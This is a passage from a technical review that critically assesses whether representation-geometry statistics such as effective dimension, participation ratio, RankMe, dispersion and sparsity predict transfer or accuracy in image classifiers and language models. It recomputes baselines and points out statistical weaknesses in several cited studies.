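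### Two sets of weights for one architecture

Chou and colleagues tested their markers on released ImageNet networks, but again within architectures. For the 20 PyTorch architectures with two official sets of weights, they predicted which set, v1 or the newer v2, would give the higher linear-probe accuracy on the nine datasets. The v2 weights always have the higher ImageNet accuracy. The prediction rule has three steps:

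1. Compute the effective dimension and effective utility for 100 random pairs of ImageNet classes to get an average and a standard error.
2. If one set of weights has the higher average on both measures, and each difference exceeds the sum of the two standard errors, predict that this set transfers better.
3. Otherwise, make no prediction.

For example, the v1 weights of RegNet-Y 8GF have a dimension of 10.32 and a utility of 0.926, compared with 8.61 and 0.903 for v2. The rule therefore picks v1, which did better on six of the nine datasets.

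Overall, the rule was right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. Chou and colleagues compare this with the 37% for ImageNet accuracy. They write that the rule gave a result for 15 architectures, but their table lists 14, which matches the total of 126 comparisons (14 × 9).

The two percentages come from different sets of comparisons. The 37% is 67 of 180 comparisons across all 20 architectures. In the 14 architectures with a verdict, v2 did better in only 40 of 126 comparisons. This makes ImageNet accuracy look even worse, but it also means that always choosing v1 does well without using any marker. The last column of the table gives the average gain in probe accuracy over choosing v2.

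| Rule | Correct out of 126 | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Higher ImageNet accuracy (always v2) | 40 (32%) | 0 |
| Always v1 | 85 (67%) | 2.3 points |
| Effective dimension and utility | 92 (73%) | 2.5 points |

The fair baseline for the 73% is therefore the 67% from always choosing v1. The rule's seven additional correct answers all come from WideResNet-50-2, the only architecture for which it picked v2. It was right on eight of the nine datasets for that architecture, where always choosing v1 would have been right on one. This is a real success for the markers, but on only one architecture.

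The six architectures for which the rule made no prediction add some support. The totals imply that v2 did better in about 27 of their 54 comparisons. So v1 did better in 72% of comparisons when the rule predicted it would, in about half when the rule made no prediction, and in 11% when the rule predicted v2, which is the order a useful marker would produce.

However, eight of the 14 architectures are RegNets, a family of convolutional networks that differ mainly in size, so the 14 are not independent tests. The rule picked v1 for all eight. It was right in 81% of the RegNet comparisons and 63% of the others. The newer recipes often add stronger data augmentation or label smoothing, and label smoothing also compressed the classes in the nine-loss study. A single change of recipe could therefore have lowered both dimension and transfer in all eight RegNets.

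The rule's accuracy also varied between datasets. It was right for all 14 architectures on Food-101 and for 13 on flowers, but for only 4 on Pets, where many of the classes are also ImageNet classes. ImageNet accuracy was a much better guide for choosing a network for Pets, as it was right for 11.

The comparison is different for the three vision transformers, whose features come from SWAG, a method that trains on a very large collection of photographs with hashtags. The v1 weights keep these features frozen and add an output layer for ImageNet, so ImageNet is not the source data for the v1 features. The v2 weights come from fine-tuning the whole network on ImageNet. The rule picked v1 for all three transformers and was right in only 12 of 27 comparisons. In the ViT-L/16, fine-tuning reduced the effective dimension from 9.56 to 6.49, the largest drop in the table, but probe accuracy on aircraft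 rose from 45.5% to 55.8%.

Chou and colleagues also tried NC1, numerical rank, participation ratio and within-class distance, alone and in pairs. All the markers and pairs they tested were right in 62% to 76% of comparisons. The scores are not strictly comparable, because each marker or pair gives no prediction for a different set of architectures, but always choosing v1 scores 67%, which is within this range. Within-class distance is the only simple statistic they tested; they did not include sparsity, covariance, pooled distance or pooled angle.

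The choice of weights also mattered less after full fine-tuning. On flowers and cars, v1 and v2 reached similar accuracies, although v1 sometimes learned faster at the start.

### Ranking the architectures in the same table

The table of results can also be used to test whether effective dimension ranks the architectures themselves, a test Chou and colleagues did not report. The calculation below gives Pearson's $r$ between effective dimension and each network's average probe accuracy over the nine datasets. It compares v1 networks only with other v1 networks, and v2 with v2, to keep the version of the weights constant.

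| Networks | Effective dimension | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 14, v1 | −0.32 | 0.85 |
| All 14, v2 | −0.61 | 0.84 |
| 11 convolutional networks, v1 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| 11 convolutional networks, v2 | 0.07 | 0.54 |

The vision transformers exaggerate the contrast because they had far more training data, so the last two rows are the fairer comparison. With only 11 networks, a correlation of about 0.5 could still be due to chance. But ImageNet accuracy looks like the better guide between architectures, even though it was usually wrong for choosing between weights within one. Effective dimension looks nearly useless between architectures. The v1 MobileNet has the highest dimension in the table, 13.07, but its average probe accuracy is 63.9%, lower than the 66.6% of the v1 RegNet-Y 8GF, which has a dimension of 10.32.

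### Fifty-two ImageNet networks

A larger study, *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Yadav, 2026), found a strong relation across architectures, though mainly with accuracy on the source data. It analysed 52 released ImageNet classifiers from 13 families, ranging from 1.2 million to 306 million parameters and from 58.1% to 85.8% accuracy.

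The main statistic is the participation ratio of the pooled features, computed at each layer from 2,000 images. Yadav calls it "effective dimension", but it uses no labels and is not the GLUE measure of the same name. The study also defines total compression as

$$C=\ln\frac{d_L}{d_1},$$

where $d_1$ and $d_L$ are the participation ratios of the first and last layers. A negative value means that the last layer uses fewer directions than the first.

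The table gives correlations with accuracy. For the partial correlations, Yadav first removed the part of each quantity explained by a linear fit on the logarithm of the parameter count.

| Quantity | ImageNet | ImageNet, partial | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio, last layer | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Total compression | −0.65 | −0.71 | −0.64 | −0.72 |
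| Highest ratio in any layer | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Lowest ratio in any layer | −0.51 | −0.39 | −0.51 | −0.39 |
| Number of layers | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

A partial correlation of 0.67 over such a varied collection is the best evidence so far that a feature statistic can rank architectures. But the number of layers, which is known without running the network, has a partial correlation of 0.61. Yadav did not control for the number of layers, so we don't know how much the participation ratio improves prediction beyond it.

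Yadav also did not control for width, the number of penultimate-layer features, which a participation ratio can't exceed. The number of parameters is a poor substitute for width. ResNet-18 has more parameters than DenseNet-121 (about 11 million versus about 8 million) but half as many features (512 versus 1,024).

Networks in the same family also resemble one another, so they are not independent data points. For a correlation of 0.67, the usual 95% interval is 0.48 to 0.80 with 52 independent networks, but 0.15 to 0.90 if each of the 13 families counts as one data point. The study reports no correlations within families, so it is unclear whether the ratio can rank two ResNets or only separates old, small designs from recent ones. This matters little in practice for ImageNet accuracy, because developers publish that figure with the weights.

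Yadav describes the CIFAR-10 columns as measuring transfer, which would make them matter more. But an ImageNet classifier has no scores for the CIFAR-10 classes, and Yadav mentions no linear probe or other new output layer. The columns might combine the features of CIFAR-10 images with ImageNet accuracy. The number of layers doesn't depend on the images, so its correlation with accuracy should then be the same in the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet columns, but it is 0.57 in one and 0.64 in the other. Until it is clear which accuracy the CIFAR-10 columns use, they are not evidence about transfer.

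### What compression adds

Yadav treats the participation ratio of the last layer, $d_L$, and total compression, $C=\ln d_L-\ln d_1$, as complementary, although $C$ is partly calculated from $d_L$. For a given first-layer ratio $d_1$, a higher $d_L$ makes $C$ higher. Yet more accurate networks have a higher $d_L$ and a lower $C$, which can happen if their $d_1$ is higher by a larger factor. For example, a network that goes from 20 directions to 10 has a $C$ of −0.69, and one that goes from 100 to 20 has a $C$ of −1.61. The second network's lower $C$ means more compression, even though its last layer keeps twice as many directions.

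Much of the correlation for compression may therefore come from the first layer. The participation ratio there depends heavily on how the architecture first processes the pixels, so $C$ could partly indicate the type of architecture.

The overlap causes a bigger problem in Yadav's test on 15 language models of the kind that generates text. The evidence there is a correlation of 0.69 between $C$ and $d_L$, which Yadav interprets as a link between compression and the quality of the features. No accuracy enters the calculation. If $\ln d_1$ and $\ln d_L$ were completely unrelated and varied equally, the correlation between $C$ and $\ln d_L$ would be

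$$\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\approx 0.71.$$

A value of 0.69 is therefore about what unrelated numbers would produce.

### Why the sign reverses

Yadav also fine-tuned eight text encoders, such as BERT, on SST-2, which involves classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The more accurate networks tended to have lower participation ratios in the last layer, with a correlation of −0.96, or −0.90 after controlling for the number of parameters. ELECTRA-base had a ratio of 1.27 and an accuracy of 95.3%, while BERT-tiny had 4.43 and 83.5%. On MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the correlation over four networks was −0.94.

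Among the ImageNet networks, a higher ratio went with better performance, but here the encoder with the highest ratio does worst on both tasks. Yadav nonetheless presents these results as confirmation that the relation holds for language as well as images.

The number of classes may explain the reversal. If the feature vectors of each class collapse to a single point, and $K$ equally common classes are equally far apart, the pooled features vary equally in $K-1$ directions. The participation ratio is then $K-1$, which is 1 for SST-2, 2 for MNLI and 999 for ImageNet if the network has enough features. As networks learn the classes better, the ratio would fall towards 1 or 2 in the text encoders and rise towards a much higher number in the image networks. The best encoders have ratios of 1.27 on SST-2 and 1.89 on MNLI, which fits this explanation. If this explanation is right, the sign depends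 on the source task, and participation ratios can't be compared between networks trained on different numbers of classes.

Even on a single source task, the values are hard to compare across experiments. Yadav trained 11 networks on CIFAR-10, and their participation ratios ranged from 1.9 to 4.2 and had a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy. DenseNet-121 had the highest ratio, 4.2, and an accuracy of 95.3%. In a separate experiment, a less accurate DenseNet-121 (88.4%) had a ratio of 10.0. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 show the same pattern. The training or the measurement must have differed between the two experiments, and that difference affected the ratio more than the choice of architecture did.

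### Adding noise and removing directions

In a separate experiment, Yadav tested whether geometry affects accuracy by adding random noise to the penultimate-layer features of a ResNet-18, a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121, all trained on CIFAR-10, without retraining them. The participation ratio rose and accuracy fell, with a correlation of −0.94 between the two changes. Yadav concludes that the relation between geometry and accuracy is causal.

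However, the noise could affect the participation ratio and accuracy separately. Independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ on each of $N$ features adds $\sigma^2$ to every eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, so the participation ratio moves towards $N$ as the noise grows. The same noise also pushes feature vectors across class boundaries, which would lower accuracy whatever happens to the ratio. The relationship is also the opposite of that in the 52 networks, where a higher ratio in the last layer went with higher accuracy.

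The individual results suggest that the ratio itself matters little. Mild noise raised the ResNet-18's ratio from 9.8 to 26.6, but accuracy fell by at most 0.25 points. Setting half of the features to zero at random raised the ratio by 41.5 and lowered accuracy by 0.86 points, while another kind of noise raised the ratio by 41.9 and lowered accuracy by only 0.43 points.

The correlation of −0.94 also pools networks that the noise affected very differently. Under the strongest noise, the two ResNets lost less than 2 points each, while the DenseNet lost 75.7. Yadav attributes the DenseNet's drop to its many connections between layers, through which small disturbances could spread. But noise added at the penultimate layer passes through only the output layer, so those connections can't spread it.

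For the opposite test, Yadav kept only the leading principal components of the features, which lowers the participation ratio. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Network | 9 components kept | 8 components kept |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | −0.15 | −2.79 |
| ResNet-34 | −0.02 | −2.08 |
| DenseNet-121 | +0.03 | −3.24 |

Yadav describes a lower ratio as better geometry and treats the stable accuracy as support for a causal link, but accuracy should have risen if a lower ratio improved it. The number of classes offers a simpler explanation here too. The means of ten classes span at most nine directions, so nine components can keep all the classes apart, while eight must lose part of the difference between some of them.

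### Scores that use target data

Transferability scores use labelled target data, so they draw on more information than any marker does. Their record across architectures gives an idea of how hard the problem is.

In *k-NN as a Simple and Effective Estimator of Transferability*, Sorkhei, Matsoukas and colleagues (2025) compared 23 existing scores in more than 42,000 experiments. In one part they varied only the architecture, fine-tuning 11 ImageNet networks on each of 12 datasets. They measured agreement using a weighted Kendall's $\tau$ that gives more importance to pairs involving the best networks. The table gives the average $\tau$ over the 12 datasets for five scores. The last column is for the relative gain over training the same architecture from scratch.

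| Score | What it measures on the target data | Final accuracy | Gain over training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMI | Spread of the features within classes | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| H-score | Variation between class means, relative to feature covariance | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| PARC | Whether images with different labels have dissimilar features | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| N-LEEP | How well clusters of features match the labels | 0.61 | −0.12 |
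| k-NN | Accuracy of a nearest-neighbours classifier | 0.60 | 0.49 |

TMI is the closest of these measures to within-class distance, and it is also based on the expectation that a larger spread means better transfer. Within single architectures, within-class distance correlated positively with transfer in every row of the CIFAR-10 sweep. Across architectures, TMI is close to useless on average, even though it uses the target images themselves. The two tests also differ in that Sorkhei and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network, which removes many of the differences that a linear probe reveals. TMI might be better at predicting probe accuracy.

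Sorkhei and colleagues proposed the k-NN score. They split the target's training images 80 to 20 and classify each image in the smaller part by its 200 most similar images in the larger part, using cosine similarity. The k-NN score was the only one with a positive average correlation in all their experiments, which also varied the type of image and the number of classes. *Benchmarking Transferability* (Kazemi, Rezvani and Baktashmotlagh, 2025) also found that how well different scores perform depends on the setting.

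A good result across architectures may mostly reflect network size. *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric* examines a standard test with 11 networks, most of them ResNets and DenseNets of several sizes. A fixed order, based mainly on size and identical for every dataset, reached an average weighted $\tau$ of 0.91, while the best transferability score, LogME, reached 0.57. The fixed order was designed to exploit the fact that the same few large networks nearly always perform best in this test, so it would not necessarily work elsewhere. When the test included only one network from each of seven families, the weighted $\tau$ of every transferability score fell below 0.6 on most datasets.

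Bolya, Mittapalli and Hoffman (2021), in *Scalable Diverse Model Selection for Accessible Transfer Learning*, identify one reason feature scores fail in mixed collections. They trained four architectures on eight source datasets, fine-tuned them on six targets, and computed each score from at most 500 labelled target images. The H-score's Pearson correlation with final accuracy averaged −0.05, compared with 0.61 for a nearest-neighbour classifier and 0.51 for a formula that uses only the number of layers and the amount of data.

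The architectures have different numbers of features, which puts their H-scores on different scales. Bolya and colleagues reduced every network's features to 32 principal components before computing the H-score, and its correlation rose from −0.05 to 0.56. The same step might improve source-data markers that depend on width, although it would also remove any information in the discarded components.

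Adding the network's depth to the scores also helped, because deeper networks can adapt more during fine-tuning. With both changes, the best score, PARC, reached a correlation of 0.70. Bolya and colleagues then added 33 networks from public repositories, trained on a wider range of data and tasks. PARC was still the best score they tested on the combined set of 65 networks, but its correlation fell to 0.52.

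## Do they work for self-supervised and language models?

Self-supervised networks learn from images or text without human labels, which rules out markers that use class labels. A statistic that needs no labels would therefore be most valuable here.

The image methods discussed below make two altered copies of each photograph, for example by cropping it and changing its colours, and train the network to give both copies similar vectors. A network could do this by giving every image the same vector, so each method has a way to prevent that. SimCLR pushes the vectors of different images apart, and VICReg penalises low variance and high covariance. The vectors may still end up varying in only a few directions.

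The training loss doesn't reliably reveal this problem or help much in choosing settings. SimCLR, for example, divides similarities by a temperature. Changing it changes the loss formula, so losses from runs with different temperatures are not comparable. Developers usually compare runs with a linear probe on labelled images, but they can't do this for a collection without labels.

### Choosing settings by effective rank

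RankMe, a method from Garrido and colleagues, picks the run whose projector output vectors have the highest effective rank, roughly the number of directions that the vectors use. The projector is a small extra network that sits on top of the main one during training and that users discard afterwards. Garrido and colleagues use the rank of its output to predict how well the main network's features will work.

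The RankMe paper evaluates 110 ResNet-50s, trained on ImageNet with five self-supervised methods, on 11 datasets, including ImageNet. The rank of each network's features was computed from 25,600 images, although 10,000 were enough to reach 95% of the final value. Among networks trained with the same method, those with a higher rank usually had better linear-probe accuracy, most clearly for DINO, a method based on clustering. The paper's correlations above 0.99 are between a network's rank on ImageNet and its rank on other datasets, not between rank and accuracy.

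The more practical test varied one training setting at a time and used RankMe to pick the value with the highest rank, or the first to reach that rank if several tied. The table gives average probe accuracy over the 11 datasets for three ways of choosing the value.

| Setting varied | Chosen by ImageNet accuracy (needs labels) | Chosen by RankMe | Chosen by alpha-ReQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg, covariance weight | 68.7% | 67.7% | 68.1% |
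| VICReg, invariance weight | 68.7% | 68.3% | 67.8% |
| VICReg, learning rate | 68.9% | 68.7% | 63.4% |
| VICReg, weight decay | 68.7% | 68.3% | 68.3% |
| SimCLR, temperature | 68.7% | 67.5% | 64.9% |
| SimCLR, learning rate | 68.7% | 68.4% | 68.2% |
| SimCLR, weight decay | 68.8% | 68.8% | 65.3% |
| DINO, teacher temperature | 72.0% | 71.8% | 71.8% |
| DINO, student temperature | 72.5% | 72.5% | 68.3% |

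RankMe loses only 0.4 points on average compared with using labels, and 1.2 points at worst. The loss on a single dataset can be larger. Choosing the covariance weight with RankMe gave 51.1% on Stanford Cars, while choosing it with labels gave 55.7%.

Alpha-ReQ, an earlier score, assumes that the variances along the principal components follow a power law, with the $k$-th largest proportional to $k^{-\alpha}$. At $\alpha=1$, the tenth component has a tenth of the variance of the first. The score rates networks higher when their $\alpha$ is close to 1. Garrido and colleagues found no clear link between accuracy and how close $\alpha$ is to 1. They also found that the power law fits badly when the vectors occupy only a few directions, which is when a warning would be useful.

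Alpha-ReQ loses 2.2 points on average in the table, but this may overstate its weakness, because its 32.3% ImageNet accuracy in the SimCLR weight-decay row could be an error. RankMe's chosen network in that row scores 68.3% on ImageNet, yet the two networks are within two points of each other on all ten other datasets. The Food-101 results are also suspicious, since every chosen network scores exactly 75.0%, even with the projector's output as features.

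Choosing hyperparameters with RankMe worked less well when labelled examples were scarce. When SimCLR networks were fine-tuned on 1% of ImageNet's labels, the temperature chosen with RankMe gave 30.9% accuracy, while the best temperature gave 34.6%. Choosing by probe accuracy on full ImageNet gave 31.3%, so the problem is not specific to rank. The best temperature depends on the number of labelled examples, as theories of compression predict.

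### Is a high rank really necessary?

Garrido and colleagues support RankMe with a bound on squared error. A linear classifier cannot produce scores whose rank exceeds that of its inputs by more than one (the extra one comes from the constants $b$). Suppose the targets are 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others, with $C$ equally common classes. The target matrix then has $C$ equal singular values, so scores of rank $R$ must leave at least this share of its squared length unexplained:

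$$1-\frac{R}{C}.$$

With 1,000 classes and a rank of 300, the share is 70%.

However, accuracy can be high even when squared error is large. If 1,000 classes are placed at equal intervals around a circle and each class's weights point towards its own position, each input gets its highest score from the correct class, so accuracy is 100% in only two dimensions. The claim that good performance requires high rank is therefore an observation about the networks in the experiments, not a mathematical necessity.

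High rank is not sufficient either, since random noise in the features also raises it. LiDAR, a later score, addresses this by treating the altered copies of each image as a class. It scales the differences between images by the variation between copies of the same image, then measures the rank of the result, so directions that contain mostly noise count for less.

All 110 networks share one architecture, so the results support using RankMe to tune a single method but don't show whether it works for choosing between a ResNet and a vision transformer.

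### Which inputs are hard for a language model?

A language model learns to predict the next token, and the text itself supplies the correct answer. The usual measure of success is perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac1L\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log p_t\Big),$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came at position $t$, and $L$ is the length of the text. A perplexity of 20 is equivalent to choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Perplexity needs no human labels, so feature statistics have a strong competitor here that self-supervised image networks lack.

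Researchers use feature statistics to identify which inputs are hard for a given model and to judge which of several models is better. Evidence that the statistics work for one purpose does not show that they work for the other, just as a correlation within one architecture does not show which architecture is better.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models*, define dispersion as the mean pairwise cosine distance between final-layer vectors. This is one minus the mean cosine similarity, so it carries almost the same information as the mean pairwise angle. They sorted 100,000 text segments by perplexity, grouped them into bins and measured dispersion within each bin. Bins with higher perplexity had lower dispersion in Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Phi and Qwen models, on encyclopedia articles, news and medical papers. In Llama-3.2-1B,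 the relation was unclear in early layers and grew stronger with depth.

Dispersion is defined only for a group of segments, so there is no segment-level correlation to compare with the binned one. Segments with similar perplexity may also have similar content. For instance, if the bins with the highest perplexity consist largely of tables and lists of names, the vectors in those bins could be close together for that reason alone.

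### Dispersion and correct answers

Li and colleagues also compared questions that a model gets right with questions it gets wrong. They built groups of 100 questions, with the share of correct answers rising from 0% in one group to 100% in another in steps of 10%. The table shows the dispersion at 0% and 100% for the smallest and largest of three Llama models.

| Dataset | 1B model, all wrong → all correct | Change | 8B model, all wrong → all correct | Change |
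|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 0.043 → 0.058 | +37% | 0.080 → 0.140 | +74% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.040 → 0.061 | +50% | 0.079 → 0.118 | +48% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 0.030 → 0.035 | +16% | 0.051 → 0.075 | +46% |
| QuAIL (reading comprehension) | 0.188 → 0.194 | +3% | 0.066 → 0.089 | +36% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.708 → 0.729 | +3% | 0.693 → 0.711 | +3% |

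Correctly answered questions are more spread out in every case, but the difference ranges from large to negligible. On MMLU, the 8B model's average angle between questions is about 31 degrees for sets of questions it answers all correctly and 23 degrees for sets it gets all wrong.

The steady rise between the extremes adds little evidence, because it follows from how the groups were built. If a share $f$ of the questions is answered correctly, the average distance over all pairs is approximately

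$$D(f)=f^2D_{RR}+(1-f)^2D_{WW}+2f(1-f)D_{RW}.$$

Here $D_{RR}$ is the average distance between two correctly answered questions, $D_{WW}$ between two wrongly answered ones, and $D_{RW}$ between one of each. For the 8B model on MMLU, the value of 0.1186 at 50% correct implies that $D_{RW}$ is about 0.127. The formula then predicts 0.098 at 20% and 0.133 at 80%, and the measured values are 0.098 and 0.134. The whole curve therefore depends only on these three distances, and it must rise steadily whenever $D_{RW}$ lies between the other two.

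The test also groups the questions using the correct answers, which someone with unlabelled questions would not have. Li and colleagues suggest sorting an unlabelled dataset by dispersion and inspecting the low end. That would first require another way to group the questions, which could affect the result. MMLU also complicates the test, because if a model's mistakes are concentrated in a few subjects, the wrongly answered questions will be similar in content.

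The perplexity of the question text was almost the same in all the groups. For the 8B model on MMLU, it was 4.42 when all answers were wrong and 4.53 when all were correct. Dispersion therefore carries information about correctness that the question's perplexity lacks. A harder test would compare dispersion with the probability the model gives to its chosen answer, which also needs no labels and is available for each question.

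Dispersion can also be used to estimate accuracy when some questions are labelled. Li and colleagues fitted a curve from dispersion to accuracy on 20% of MMLU, used another 10% to choose the type of curve, and predicted accuracy on the rest with average errors of 1.4 to 2.2 points. But if they used the standard test set of about 14,000 questions, measuring accuracy on a random 20% (2,800 questions) and assuming it was the same on the rest would give a lower average error, about 0.8 points. The curve would be more useful for new questions of different difficulty, if the relation between dispersion and accuracy stayed the same.

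### Sparsity and difficulty, problem by problem

Jin and colleagues measured sparsity instead, and unlike dispersion it has a value for each input. They took the final-layer vector of the last token of the prompt and computed its top-10% energy, the share of squared length in the largest tenth of the entries. (They also report an "effective rank", but this describes how evenly one vector's squared length is spread over its entries and is not the quantity in RankMe.)

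On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems in five levels of difficulty, vectors were sparser at harder levels, with correlations above 0.89 in absolute value for Qwen2.5-7B. The same study reports much weaker correlations, apparently calculated problem by problem, for DeepMath-103K, a larger collection with finer difficulty scores.

| Measurement of top-10% energy | Correlation with difficulty | Variance explained |
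|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, final layer, five MATH-500 levels | above 0.89 | above 79% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, final layer, DeepMath problems | 0.27 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, final layer, DeepMath problems | 0.13 | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, layer 8, DeepMath problems | −0.09 | 1% |

Averaging can account for most of the difference. If single problems have a correlation of $r$ and each level contains $n$ problems, the correlation between difficulty and the level averages is approximately

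$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2+(1-r^2)/n}}.$$

MATH-500 has 100 problems per level on average, so a correlation of 0.2 across single problems would rise to 0.90 when the problems in each level are averaged. The correlation of 0.89 is also imprecise because it is computed from five points, and its usual 95% interval runs from 0.04 to 0.99.

For Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 DeepMath problems, Jin and colleagues report p-values below $10^{-119}$. This rules out chance, but with so many problems, a correlation of only about 0.23 is enough to produce such a p-value. They acknowledge that the effect is noisy for individual inputs. Sparsity is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular problem is hard, though it could help to compare the average difficulty of two large sets of problems.

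It is also unclear whether sparsity responds to difficulty itself. When Jin and colleagues made multiple-choice questions harder by raising the number of options from 10 to 20, sparsity rose. But the extra options also lengthen the prompt, and in a separate experiment sparsity rose with the length of the background text. Length cannot explain everything, because a single unrelated word before a simple question produced much sparser vectors than a full sentence on a related subject (top-5% energy of 0.76 versus 0.57). Sparsity may partly reflect how unusual a prompt is.

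Jin and colleagues used the measure to choose worked examples for the prompt that were similar to the new problem in both content and sparsity. Qwen2.5-7B then solved 76.6% of MATH-500, compared with 75.2% with the best competing method. The difference is seven problems, which could easily be chance.

Dispersion and sparsity may measure the same thing. Timkey and van Schijndel found that a few large features can dominate the final-layer vectors of language models. If those features made up a larger share of each vector on hard inputs, the vectors would be sparser and point in more similar directions. For example, a dispersion of 0.08 instead of 0.14 would mean that a shared direction accounts for about 92% of each vector's squared length instead of 86%. Recomputing both statistics without the largest features would test this explanation.

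### Which language model is better?

Even among the three Llama models, the ranking by dispersion of final-layer vectors changes with the dataset. For correctly answered MMLU questions, dispersion is 0.058 in the 1B model, 0.153 in the 3B model and 0.140 in the 8B model. On QuAIL it falls with model size, from 0.194 to 0.126 to 0.089. Choosing the model with the highest dispersion would therefore select the 3B model on MMLU and the 1B model on QuAIL.

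Sparsity has a similar problem during training. Jin and colleagues trained a small transformer on artificial facts and measured its sparsity by top-5% energy. This rose from 0.275 at the start to about 0.318 after 1,300 steps, then fell to 0.278 after 5,000 steps, while accuracy went from about 10% to 75%. The network therefore had almost the same sparsity before and after training.

Li and colleagues choose between models using a different quantity, the "dispersion gap". For mathematics, they take the rows of the output matrix $W$ for the digits and a set of everyday words, then add the average distance between digits to the average distance between digits and everyday words. Computing it requires no input text because it is computed from weights rather than feature vectors.

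The table shows the gap, measured by straight-line distance, and the accuracy on the MATH benchmark for models from the Qwen family. The distilled models were trained on a stronger model's answers.

| Size | General model | Mathematics model | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 2.13, 35.0% | 2.59, 49.8% | 2.64, 83.9% |
| 7B | 1.43, 49.8% | 2.09, 55.4% | 2.15, 92.8% |
| 14B | 2.15, 55.6% | – | 2.21, 93.9% |

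Among models of the same size, a larger gap goes with higher accuracy. Li and colleagues also state that the gap ranks nine models perfectly, with Spearman correlations above 0.95. Their tables list only eight models, and the correlation over those eight is 0.43, or 0.14 with cosine distance. The 1.5B mathematics model has a larger gap than the distilled 14B model but scores 44 points lower in accuracy.

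Even among models of the same size, the test is not demanding, because you can tell from the models' names which ones had extra training in mathematics. The ranking also depends on the choice of distance. CodeLlama-7B solves 33.5% of the HumanEval programming tasks and Llama2-7B solves 12.2%. For writing code, the gap correctly ranks CodeLlama-7B higher with straight-line distance, but ranks Llama2-7B higher with cosine distance.

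Li and colleagues also followed a single model, Olmo-7B, through 30 training checkpoints. The gap's rank correlation with accuracy was 0.90 on mathematics problems and 0.95 on programming tasks. But both the gap and accuracy tend to rise during training, so the number of training steps might predict accuracy just as well. Yadav's test on 15 language models contains no measure of accuracy, so it can't show whether these statistics predict it.

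### Pushing the vectors apart

To test whether dispersion affects performance, Li and colleagues added it to the training loss of a small GPT-2 model:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}-\lambda\,\bar d.$$

Here $\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual next-token loss, $\bar d$ is the mean cosine distance between the final-layer vectors in a batch, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training pushes those vectors apart. In one experiment they trained on Wikipedia text alone, and in another they added Python code and pushed apart only pairs with one vector from each source. In a third, on Wikipedia text, they instead rewarded the model for placing vectors close together. The table shows perplexity after 1,000 steps at the learning rate that worked best for the ordinary Wikipedia model.

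| Training | Ordinary loss | With the extra term |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, vectors pushed apart | 83.0 | 82.0 |
| Wikipedia and code, tested on Wikipedia | 166.9 | 155.2 |
| Wikipedia and code, tested on code | 22.1 | 20.5 |
| Wikipedia, vectors pulled together | 83.0 | 101.7 |

Pushing vectors apart helped in every comparison, but the gain on Wikipedia alone is very small. The ordinary model's perplexity fell from 166.2 to 83.0 between steps 500 and 1,000, and at that average rate a one-point improvement is equivalent to about nine extra steps. With two sources the gain is larger, equivalent to about 75 steps on Wikipedia text. These runs cover only the beginning of training, so they don't show whether a fully trained model would be better or would just reach the same performance slightly sooner.

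Li and colleagues also tried 11 values of $\lambda$ at each learning rate and kept the one that did best on validation data, which slightly favours the method. Pulling vectors together harms performance much more than pushing them apart improves it. This suggests that a model needs some spread between vectors to distinguish contexts, but that ordinary training already provides most of it. Li and colleagues do not regard causation as settled.

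### Predicting the result of fine-tuning

Statistics can also help as part of a larger set of measurements. Luo, Long and colleagues (2026), in *TuneAhead*, predict how well a language model will perform after fine-tuning on a given dataset with given settings. Their system has three steps:

1. Compute 14 properties of the dataset, such as its size, the share of near-duplicates and the model's perplexity on it.
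2. Fine-tune the model for 100 steps and compute 10 properties of this short run, such as how fast and how smoothly the loss falls.
3. Feed all 24 numbers to a set of decision trees that has learned from earlier complete runs.

One of these inputs, sparsity, is calculated from the gradients used to update the weights, so it is not a statistic of feature vectors. The most influential inputs were the stability of the loss and a measure of its flatness around the current weights.

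On 370 held-out runs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the predictions of MMLU accuracy had a root-mean-square error of 1.47 percentage points. Using only the dataset properties raised the error to 3.50 points, and using only the short run raised it to 3.38. A method based on the results of smaller models had an error of 2.11 points. Completing only the runs with a predicted accuracy of at least 55% would have saved 58% of the computation and kept 94.5% of the runs that reached 55%.

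These results show that early measurements that take little compute can predict the outcome of fine-tuning, but they don't show how much any feature statistic contributes. The predictor also has to learn from complete runs of the same base model. Luo and colleagues collected about 1,300 runs for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With 400 runs for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the typical error was 5.02 points.
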